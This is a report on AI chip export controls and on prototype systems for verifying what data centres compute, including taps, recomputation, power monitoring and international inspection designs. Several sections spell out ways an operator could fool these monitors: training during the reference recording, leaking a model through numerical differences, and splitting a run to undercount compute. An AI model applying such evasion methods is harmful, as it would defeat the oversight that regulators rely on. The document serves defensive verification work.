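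Rehman, who does not claim legal expertise, also objects to the word "periodic". If a data centre knows when the auditors are coming, it can borrow chips to replace missing ones or remove chips it shouldn't have. IAEA inspectors avoid this by arriving on random dates at short notice. The March version doesn't require anything similar, though Commerce could add such a rule itself.

Supporters argue that location checks would allow more trade. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that without them, BIS must choose between broad restrictions that push buyers toward Chinese chips and looser ones that allow smuggling. The group campaigns for the bill, but the argument is reasonable, because an official who can check where chips went has less reason to refuse the sale.

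The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Negotiators then produced a joint text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026).

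The Chip Security Act had not passed as of 9 December. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the joint text that day, with final votes in both chambers to follow, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. If negotiators kept the one-year limit from March and the president signed the bill before the end of the year, Commerce would have until late 2027 to impose the requirement.

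### Two accounts of what is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia took a different view in private. In a November interview with MIT Technology Review, he summed up the company's answer as "yeah, of course we can do this".

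*Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Foster conceded Nvidia's staff "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. As a co-sponsor, Foster has an interest in presenting the technology as ready. But his account is more believable because Nvidia announced within three weeks of the interview that it would require location software for some customers.

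Nvidia can be right that its newer chips could answer a timed challenge, even though the association is right that nobody has shown such a system working on a large scale against dishonest owners. The association also represents companies whose chips may lack suitable signing hardware. CSET proposes letting companies try different methods for a while before BIS requires a particular one. That would address the "untested" objection better than more argument about feasibility, provided that BIS let outside testers try to fool the system and published the results.

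According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The licence would be verified before the chip could connect. This would go much further than a location check, which can only show that a chip is in the wrong place, because it could stop the chip from being useful there.

### China's objections and Nvidia's replies

China's government had already accused Nvidia of building in this kind of control. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator called Nvidia to a meeting over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. The regulator apparently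 relied on these unnamed experts and offered no technical evidence of its own.

Nvidia replied that its chips "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". PC Guide reported that the company repeated this statement when it introduced Fleet Intelligence. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. According to Tom's Hardware, it was unclear whether Nvidia could disable a chip in a forbidden country, but TechRound quoted the company as saying that there is "no kill switch" and that no remote actor can turn its chips off.

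Fleet Intelligence is consistent with that denial, because it estimates location using software that the customer installs and can read. It doesn't support attestation on the Hopper generation, which includes the H20, so it is also poor evidence for China's accusation about that chip. But "no hardware tracking" doesn't rule out locating chips with software, and Nvidia is now making that software compulsory for some customers. Chinese officials also can't verify the denial by reading the software's code, since a hidden function could be in the chip or its firmware.

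The Chip Security Act includes a clause meant to calm these fears. As quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, it bars anyone from interpreting the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places. The quoted wording means only that the act doesn't require kill switches, though the group presents it as a ban on them. A manufacturer could still add one, and Congress could still pass Foster's licensing plan a year later. A foreign buyer deciding whether to depend on American chips for a decade would have to consider both possibilities.

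### How this differs from safeguards

Fleet Intelligence and nuclear safeguards use some of the same techniques. In both, the operator supplies records, a device produces evidence that is harder to alter, and someone occasionally visits the site. They differ mainly in who runs the checks and on whose behalf.

A country under comprehensive safeguards has signed an agreement that sets out what inspectors may do, and the IAEA works for its member states as a whole. The United States, by contrast, decides alone where American chips may go. A cloud company in Malaysia accepts Nvidia's software as a condition of buying chips, whether or not the Malaysian government has agreed to any checks. If the company disputes a result, it has to dispute it with its own supplier, which is acting under a foreign government's authority. The third-party verifier that CSET proposes would remove the supplier's conflict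 of interest, but BIS would still certify the verifier.

Nvidia's requirement applies only outside the United States, and the March version of the Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, so neither gives Malaysia or China any information about how many chips American companies have or where they keep them. IAEA safeguards are also unequal, since the five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer for inspection. But the other members accepted this in a treaty that also commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, whereas the chip rules don't commit the United States to any limit on its own computing power.

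Export enforcement mostly doesn't require China's cooperation. The United States wants to keep chips from China, and it can ask Malaysian buyers where theirs are without China's consent. But the lack of cooperation limits what officials can learn. China has declared no stock of smuggled chips for anyone to check, and owners there have no reason to let a smuggled chip respond to a signal from an American server. If 800 chips disappear from Malaysia, BIS may learn that they are gone, but it can't use the same system to find them in China.

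## Prototypes that check what a data centre is computing

Knowing where a chip is doesn't show whether it is training a forbidden model. To check what chips are computing, most researchers want to record the data entering and leaving a data centre and then redo a random sample of the work. Others try to infer what the chips are computing from their power use. As of December 2026, the known hardware projects cover racks of chips at most, and the best-documented experiments used one or two chips each.

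### From the network cable to a verdict

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published online for comment, describes a complete verification system. It is designed for a hard case, in which the operator and the verifier are rival states with highly skilled hackers. The operator may want to break the agreement secretly, and the verifier may want to steal the operator's models. The system should work with existing chips and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

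Suppose a customer's question to a chatbot reaches a group of AI servers through a fibre-optic cable, and the answer goes back the same way. A device called a network tap copies everything that passes along the cable. Without interpreting the contents, the tap divides the stream into blocks and calculates a hash of each one, the same kind of fingerprint that a chip makes of its firmware. It sends the hashes to both the operator and the verifier, who each record the arrival times.

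The operator keeps the data behind the hashes, or enough information to recreate it, and never sends the data to the verifier. The operator also keeps a list of which hashes belong to which job. It can't rewrite an answer later, because the new version's hash wouldn't match the one the verifier already holds. Fuel plants commit themselves in much the same way when they send their records to the IAEA's electronic mailbox before an inspection.

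Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends them to a sealed facility inside the data centre. The operator must supply the matching data and details of the model that produced it. Computers in the facility hash the data again to confirm that it is the data that passed through the tap. They then run the declared model on the customer's question and compare the result with the recorded answer. They can also check whether the job follows the agreement's rules, for instance by confirming that the model is on an approved list.

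If everything matches, the verifier learns only that those hashes passed. Nuclear researchers built a similar system, CIVET, which analyses radiation readings from a warhead and gives inspectors only a "go" or "no-go" result, so they don't learn the warhead's design.

An operator that can't produce the data for a hash has failed the check. A recomputed answer that differs from the recorded one is harder to interpret, because the operator may have lied about the model or a machine may have malfunctioned. The draft calls for the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate but doesn't specify the procedure. This gap is serious because, if the verifier checked 1,000 blocks a day and one in 1,000 failed for innocent reasons, there would be an average of one investigation a day, and a cheater could dismiss a real violation as another malfunction.

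### How large a block to hash

A hashed block can end partway through an answer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the example of a tap that hashes 150 network packets at a time, with one token in each packet. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the other 40 tokens go into the next hash. To account for the first hash, the operator has to supply both questions and both answers.

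Using smaller blocks requires storing more hashes but reduces the work that must be redone for each check. Very small blocks would also leak information. A language model typically chooses from about 200,000 possible tokens, so a verifier who received a hash for every token could hash all 200,000 and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could work out any plausible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens together or hashing many packets at once.

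As with counting chips, 300 random checks would catch a 1% rate of false blocks about 95% of the time, however large the data centre. At 150 tokens each, those 300 blocks contain 45,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip can generate 2,000 tokens a second, so a single chip could redo the sample in about 23 seconds at best. It would take longer in practice, because the chip would also have to process the questions and might have to reproduce other requests the original chip was handling at the same time.

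A small sample is enough to deter an operator that cares about staying undetected, because the verifier needs to catch it only once.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

The design doesn't rely on attestation because, according to the draft, rival states will practically never agree on a chip both can trust. Researchers have demonstrated forms of sabotage that are almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control experts spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

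Each side can check the other's equipment. The verifier supplies the tap, which worries the operator because the tap has access to customers' data. A glass splitter in the tap's outgoing cable therefore sends part of the light to the operator, who gets a copy of everything the tap transmits. The operator can calculate the same hashes from its own records and check whether the tap has sent anything else.

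The operator also passes the hashes through its own device, which sends them on as a fresh signal in case the tap has hidden information in their timing or in the light itself. The operator could use this device to change the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the outgoing signal to the verifier's equipment. Both sides still have to trust the splitters and the one-way links, but these contain no computing parts, and either side can take samples apart to inspect them.

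The sealed facility contains at least three computers from different supply chains. The operator, the verifier and a third party each trust a different one. All the computers process the same data, and the facility releases a result only if they agree. The verifier would therefore accept a false "match" only if someone had also compromised the verifier's own computer.

Rerunning a large model requires a powerful AI chip, which may come from a manufacturer that one side distrusts. In this design, the chip receives the customer's question but not the recorded answer. A much simpler processor compares the chip's answer with the recorded one, so a compromised chip can't pass the check by copying the recorded answer.

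This arrangement still requires trust, but in the security of the building rather than in the chips. The taps are useless if the operator has another way to communicate with the chips, so guards, cameras and sensors have to monitor who enters the data centre, whether anyone has moved the cables, and whether the servers emit suspicious radio or sound signals. A government that refuses to admit foreign inspectors therefore couldn't use this system as an alternative to inspections.

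### Work that never crosses the cable

A tap at the edge of a data centre records only what goes in and out. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly prevent hidden work inside, although it makes the results hard to get out. This restriction is useful because a secretly trained model has little value if nobody can copy it or query it. If the operator served that model to customers under the declared model's name, its answers would fail the recomputation check.

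Spare capacity can also be a sign of hidden training. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that could together generate 200 million tokens a second, but its records account for only 140 million. The remaining 30% of capacity equals 30,000 chips, which may be idle because demand is low at night or may be training a model. At the speed assumed earlier for H100s working with 8-bit numbers, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days.

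One way to rule this out is to fill the chips' memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model. The verifier then asks for random pieces of that data and times the replies, since a machine that had to fetch a piece from elsewhere would take longer. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* estimates this would take tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. The author knows of no demonstration that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

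### Why two honest runs can differ

Recomputation is complicated because the same model doesn't always give exactly the same output. Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps four significant digits might have to add 1.000, 0.0004 and 0.0004. If it starts with 1.000, it rounds away each small number and gets 1.000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.0008, and the total rounds to 1.001.

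An AI chip adds up thousands of numbers at a time. How it groups them depends on the type of chip, the software, the way the work is divided between chips and the number of requests in progress. Different groupings can give slightly different totals. The difference is usually too small to notice, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change.

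A verifier who insisted on identical answers could end up accusing honest operators. Allowing for small differences would give a dishonest operator room to hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this room at about 0.1 bits per token, after the best available checks. For 200,000 chips generating 2,000 tokens a second each, that comes to:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

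At that rate, an operator could get a one-terabyte model out of the data centre in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer, but the leak is far larger than any other expected to remain.

The best remedy is to make the calculation repeatable. The operator would record the chip type, the exact model, the software versions and how it divided the work between chips. These rarely change while the model is running. The number of requests handled together changes, but the operator can log it as one whole number per step. The verifier could then reproduce the original order of the additions, even in software on a different kind of chip.

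The draft reports exact replay for Qwen3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model, using software not yet optimised for speed. Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek has published software that gives repeatable results in a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of performance. The numerical problem therefore looks solvable for inference if the operator keeps good records.

### Proofs instead of a sealed room

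Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed facility. They would let the operator prove mathematically that a certain model produced a certain answer, without revealing the model. The draft treats this as a backup plan because such proofs take a lot of computing. One system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters.

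At that speed, proving the 45,000 tokens in the earlier sample would take about five hours on one chip. That would be acceptable for a daily check, although frontier models are much larger. Rounding is a bigger obstacle, because these proofs work with whole numbers and nobody has yet made them reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding with a reasonable amount of computation.

### Who is building the hardware

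*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 post by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two hardware projects. Amodo is combining network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It uses DiFR, a statistical method for judging whether a model probably produced an answer, despite small numerical differences. The firm is also working on the separate parts, including network packet hashing, tap design, power analysis and ways to wipe memory.

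Amodo's system, which it calls a pilot, is a prototype by the definition used here because Amodo doesn't mention an outside verifier judging a real operator's declarations. The post gives no test results and doesn't name a funder.

Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the system, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. Amodo doesn't name the government or say who pays for the racks. The system is still a prototype, since a research cluster isn't a commercial data centre with its own secrets to protect. But its test arrangement is the more convincing one, because Lucid can't limit the tests to attacks it expects the system to survive or withhold the results of attacks that succeed.

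Both descriptions are the companies' own. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an article in TIME, describes the developers of this technology as "a small group of engineers". They may soon have more support because, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to back work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

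The Oxford design is at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues specify a "Secure Gateway Device" in a paper that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026. The device would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, where it would hash the traffic, overwrite parts of each packet where an operator could hide a message, and send packets out on a fixed schedule. Some of the replacement values have to be random. To prevent either side from controlling them, the operator and the verifier would each commit to a number before seeing the other's and then combine the two.

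Nobody had built the device when the paper came out. A simulation written in Python handled about 39 million bits per second, while Cankaya and colleagues expect a site with 100,000 chips to send out as much as 320 billion, roughly 8,000 times more. The simulation's speed is a poor guide to whether the device is feasible, because other engineers have built hardware that cleans up network traffic at 100 billion bits per second, and several such devices could share the load. The researchers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they want specialists to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

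*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 1 December 2026) concluded that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. The writer, who doesn't claim to be an expert, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres restart for permitted work.

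### Watching the current

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that senses the current supplied to a GPU with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around the power cable. The method doesn't touch the network or the chip's software. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, training a model or running inference.

A statistical model then learned what the current looked like during permitted work, which in this experiment meant idling and inference. It flagged any short stretch of the recording, or "window", that didn't resemble permitted work, so it needed no examples of training runs. This is a sensible design for a monitor, because a verifier can't collect examples of every kind of cheating in advance.

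The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These are excellent results for an external sensor, but the sample is small. With no misses in 188 independent episodes, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.6% (at 95% confidence), and it could be higher for a disguise that Kimpson didn't try. One false alarm is also too few to give a reliable rate, and the long-run average could plausibly be anything from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks.

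The method's main weakness is the recording of permitted work that the monitor learns from. When Kimpson left idling out of this recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which is annoying but obvious. But if the operator trains a model while the recording is being made, the monitor can miss hidden training later and still raise no alarm during permitted work, so it would appear to the verifier to be working perfectly.

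So the verifier needs some other way to know what the chip was doing during the reference recording. Recomputation could provide this if the recording covered only work that the sealed facility had already checked. Recomputation would then confirm a small sample of the work, and the current sensor would monitor the chip the rest of the time.

Even a reliable alarm would show only that a chip was doing something other than its permitted work. It wouldn't identify the model or measure how much compute the training used. Reinforcement learning could be harder to detect than the cases Kimpson reports, because much of its computation is ordinary inference.

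### Estimating FLOP from outside

In another 2026 experiment, a researcher supported by the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory tried to measure the amount of training compute directly, using a workstation with two V100s, an older Nvidia chip. The estimator had access to the chips' power draw, their memory activity and the amount of data passing between them, but not to the training code.

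The basic idea is to subtract the energy that went into other things and divide what is left by the energy needed for each operation:

FLOP = (energy above idle − memory − data links − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per FLOP

The researcher set up 91 small training jobs of different shapes and kept the 88 that used both chips at least 80% of the time on average. Each job ran ten times. The researcher calibrated the formula on two-thirds of the jobs and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits. Software that could see the calculations provided the true number of operations for comparison.

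| Estimator | Median error on honest jobs |
|---|---|
| Formula with all three signals | 15.1% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | 10.4% |

Surprisingly, the formula did better without the memory and network readings. If that holds for larger systems, a verifier might need only power meters, which are much easier to install than taps on the connections between chips. A small neural network using features derived from all three signals reduced the median error further.

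The researcher then played an operator trying to hide compute. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. The neural network had been the most accurate on honest jobs but was also the easiest to fool. In a separate test, the monitoring program counted one training run as four. Each of the four would seem to have used only part of the total compute, so a run above a legal threshold could appear to fall below it.

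A 41% error would be enough to hide a run well above the EU's threshold. A run that used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would look like one of about 9 × 10²⁴, the total declared in the worked example. An estimate with a 10% error would still be useful for checking a developer's declaration, given the European Commission's 30% margin, though the verifier would have to adjust for repeated forward passes.

The experiment was easier than real verification in several ways. The jobs processed random tokens and all used 16-bit numbers. The readings came from the chips' own sensors, and the test's rules did not allow attacks to tamper with them. The same person designed the estimator and the attacks, so an independent team might find more effective attacks.

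*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that even an accurate FLOP total would not be enough for an agreement between rival states, because it would not show whether a company had used an unapproved model or put an approved one to a banned use. That is a good reason to record individual jobs, but it doesn't make the total useless for laws like the AI Act.

### From one rack to 100,000 chips

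The largest test reported for each project is far smaller than a frontier data centre.

| Project | Largest test setup reported | Who tries to fool it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo's recomputation system | One rack of H200s | Not stated | Prototype |
| Lucid Computing's test racks | Racks of H100 servers | Government-funded red team | Prototype with outside testers |
| Oxford gateway device | Software simulation | Nobody in the published work | Design |
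| Kimpson's current monitor | A GPU | Its maker | Prototype |
| External FLOP estimator | Two V100s | Its maker | Prototype |

False alarms are the most obvious problem with scaling up the current monitor. It raises one every 8.8 hours, which is tolerable for a single chip, but the same rate across 100,000 chips would mean about 11,400 an hour. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised one together, because a large training run would involve thousands of chips at once. This would probably remove most false alarms, unless something like a software update set off many monitors at the same time.

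The FLOP estimator might become more accurate with more chips if its errors were random, because they would partly cancel out. But an operator who wanted to skew the estimate would use the same settings on every chip, so the errors would all be in the same direction, like those from a badly calibrated scale in a nuclear plant.

Recomputation scales better for inference than for training. A group of a few hundred chips can answer customers' questions largely on its own, so the verifier can tap the cables around each group. During a large training run, chips throughout the data centre constantly exchange partial results. The verifier then has to either tap only the cables around the entire cluster, and see much less of what happens inside, or tap the very fast cables between the chips.

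Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's upfront price. Taps on the internal optical cables would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, even if they recorded only random samples of the traffic. For a data centre with 100,000 H100s at $34,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3.4 billion. As percentages of that figure, the outer taps would cost less than $340,000 and the internal ones about $7 million to $51 million. Both are affordable, so the engineering is a bigger concern than the price.

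A splitter weakens the light in an optical cable, and engineers don't yet know whether enough would reach the other end at the speeds that AI chips need. Amodo is investigating this. Inside a rack, chips often communicate through copper wires, which a glass splitter can't tap. A copper tap has to read the electrical signal and copy it electronically. Cankaya expects such a tap to be costly, to require help from companies that make networking chips, and to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

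Storage is less of a problem. In the most wasteful case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a site with 100,000 chips sends every token in its own packet and the tap hashes each packet separately. The verifier would have to store 200 petabytes (200 million gigabytes) of hashes a year, and the operator 1,260 petabytes of data. The operator's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Hashing 150 packets at a time would reduce the verifier's storage to about 1.3 petabytes.

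The sealed facilities may be harder to deploy in large numbers than the taps. Putting one in every data centre keeps the operator's data on site, but each one adds a place where secrets could leak to the verifier. Sharing a few facilities would leave fewer places to guard, but the operator would have to send sensitive data off site, even if only in encrypted form. Cankaya would start with an inference-only demonstration, which avoids the fast internal cables but leaves training for later.

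## Who would run international verification, and what blocks a pilot

No organisation has the job of building the sealed facility that verification would need in a data centre, guarding it and deciding what happens when a check fails. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but neither appears to have publicly agreed to let the other check anything.

### What governments have agreed to

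The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief on verification describes a system that the Board thinks is already technically feasible. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would confirm that they had done so before giving them access. The brief gives the views of independent scientists and does not commit the UN or its members to anything.

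That could work for developers who rent their chips. It would do little to check a developer that owns its data centres, because the same company would both send and confirm the notification. The Board suggests starting with self-reporting and digital logs that are hard to falsify, since advanced security features for chips would take a few years to develop and install widely.

The AI developers' request of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a statement by individual employees rather than by the companies. One version has 1,171 signatories, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the number had passed 1,200 by 30 July. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance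 tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

The statement doesn't mention verification, though a company that slowed down would want to know whether its rivals had too. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to the Chinese list of outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the dialogue's purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The White House text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) is nearly identical but calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither passage mentions verification or inspections,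 or sets a limit that inspectors could check.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Around the same time, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

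US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is the most specific agreement reported, but it would be very hard to verify, because an outsider can't tell from a missile strike whether a person approved it.

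The September texts contain no commitment to verification, and the accounts of the November talks don't report one. None of these documents mentions a pilot. The engineering firm Amodo describes only two projects under way, its own and Lucid Computing's. No trial by a state, a national AI safety institute or the UN appears to be public, though there may have been one that wasn't publicized.

### Who could do the checking

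The IAEA's powers come from agreements with states, and a similar agency for AI would need its own. The US-China dialogue may not lead to any. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects to a proposal to use the dialogue to seek constraints on both countries' AI, because that would treat the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. It cites a more limited idea from the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks the two governments could set up a way to manage crises.

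A pilot needs much less authority than a treaty, because two governments can test equipment on each other's territory without accepting any limit on their AI. It would be simpler for each country to send its own specialists to the other than to have a neutral organisation run the test. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that rivals may struggle to find a third party that they all trust.

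Inspectors could begin with fairly ordinary methods, such as questioning staff and examining the hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with this access would make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible at sites they visit, but it doesn't help with sites they have never heard of.

Companies could also start domestically, without an agreement with China. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that developers regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. The reports would reassure China only if Beijing trusted the auditors.

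China would need a reason to join any bilateral verification arrangement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) mention an overlooked one in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. If the United States could check how exported chips were used, it might replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules, which could let American companies sell more chips to China. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that the Shenzhen meeting left open, so the United States could still offer looser controls in exchange for verification.

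### Six layers of checks

Baker, who wrote the nuclear case study described earlier, led a team that designed a complete verification system based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. The system covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so it does not apply to smaller users.

They divide the task into two parts. The verifier has to confirm that declared work follows the rules, which means checking that models and their outputs came from the declared process and then testing those models. It also has to confirm that there is no undeclared work, either at known data centres or at hidden ones. Six kinds of check would contribute to this:

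| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Power and other sensors | Trusted computers rerun some of the work and check that the declared total fits the readings | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
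| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each country uses its own spies and surveillance | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and they call the six "largely independent". How reliable the six layers are together depends heavily on whether they are independent. If they were, and each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time.

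But the layers share weaknesses. The taps and the sensors both depend on trusted computers to analyse their data, so someone who compromised those computers could defeat both. Whistleblowing and interviews rely on the same staff, who are also likely sources for foreign spies. If the six layers worked as only three independent ones (chips, external devices and people), the chance of missing the violation would be 12.5%.

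Whistleblowing is easy to set up, but it works best against large conspiracies. If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. Whistleblowing will become less effective as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will need to know about a violation.

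Baker and colleagues write that states could get some assurance from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence with little preparation. They expect that the layers that use chips, taps and sensors will probably be possible to circumvent until engineers make substantial progress on a long list of problems.

### The Oxford design

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, adopts assumptions that make verification harder. It assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do. It also assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work.

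Their system has two main parts. Data centres would install hardware built only for verification, and the countries would create a "mutually verified data center", whose equipment and security each side had checked. That data centre would analyse sensitive evidence without revealing it to either side.

The report's main finding is that states could already verify many AI agreements, though most of these involve cooperation on something other than limits. For example, countries could pool resources for a shared goal, because members of a joint project can see how it spends their money. They could also share knowledge or chips, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse. Harack and colleagues judge that rules about data centre computations cannot be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

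| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Thousands of AI chips used for months | Data centres of all sizes, and several other kinds of agreement |
| Main equipment | Chip features, taps, sensors and trusted computers | Single-purpose devices and a mutually verified data centre |
| Possible with little new technology | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Pooling resources, and sharing knowledge or chips |
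| Condition for verifying limits on AI development | Progress on listed research problems | A few years of serious effort (five in their ratings) |

Baker and colleagues' system is more practical for a first agreement because its scope is narrower. But if training across small sites becomes efficient, a developer could split a forbidden run into pieces too small for the system to cover. Harack and colleagues' assumption would then be correct, and verification would have to cover many more buildings.

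The agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it looks because their contributors overlap. Miles Brundage is an author of both, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board thanks Brundage, Baker, Harack and Trager for taking part in the expert discussion behind its brief. Even so, the expert estimates in that brief ranged as far as "total impossibility", so not all specialists share the reports' optimism.

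### Keys and chips from the other side

A company that controls the certificates for a chip's signing keys could certify a fake chip. Under a US-China agreement, Nvidia might vouch for American data centres and Huawei for Chinese ones, which would satisfy neither government.

The best answer is to let no single key decide the result. Each country could install its own measuring device and sign its own readings, and a check would pass only if both sets agreed. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar rule for equipment that can also enforce limits, such as a chip that stops without a licence: several parties would have to approve any enforcement. That would prevent the United States from unilaterally shutting down a Chinese data centre, but it could also let China veto action against its own violation.

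Separate keys don't protect against a back door inside the AI chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wants several countries to audit the hardware and software together, with better security from the factory to the data centre. A good hardware audit would compare the finished chip with its published design, but Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an open research problem.

Until someone solves it, devices outside the chip, such as the network taps described earlier, are a better basis for agreement.

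### Company secrets and military sites

Evidence detailed enough to identify a model could help a rival steal it. Some recent chips support confidential computing, which keeps data private while a program is using it. For example, a developer supplies a model, an evaluator supplies test questions, and both review the program that runs the test. Each learns only the final result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says confidential computing can already support some kinds of verification but probably isn't secure against everything a state could do.

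The mutually verified data centre is meant for the harder cases. Both governments could examine its construction, guard it and approve the software it ran. An attacker would then have to get past two rival security services. But a successful attack could expose secrets from many companies at once, so it would make sense for the centre to receive only small samples and delete them after each check.

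Another approach is to collect less information. Power meters and sensors that measure traffic between chips reveal nothing directly about the model, and engineers could add them to existing equipment. However, the Board notes that these devices can't confirm what the chips computed.

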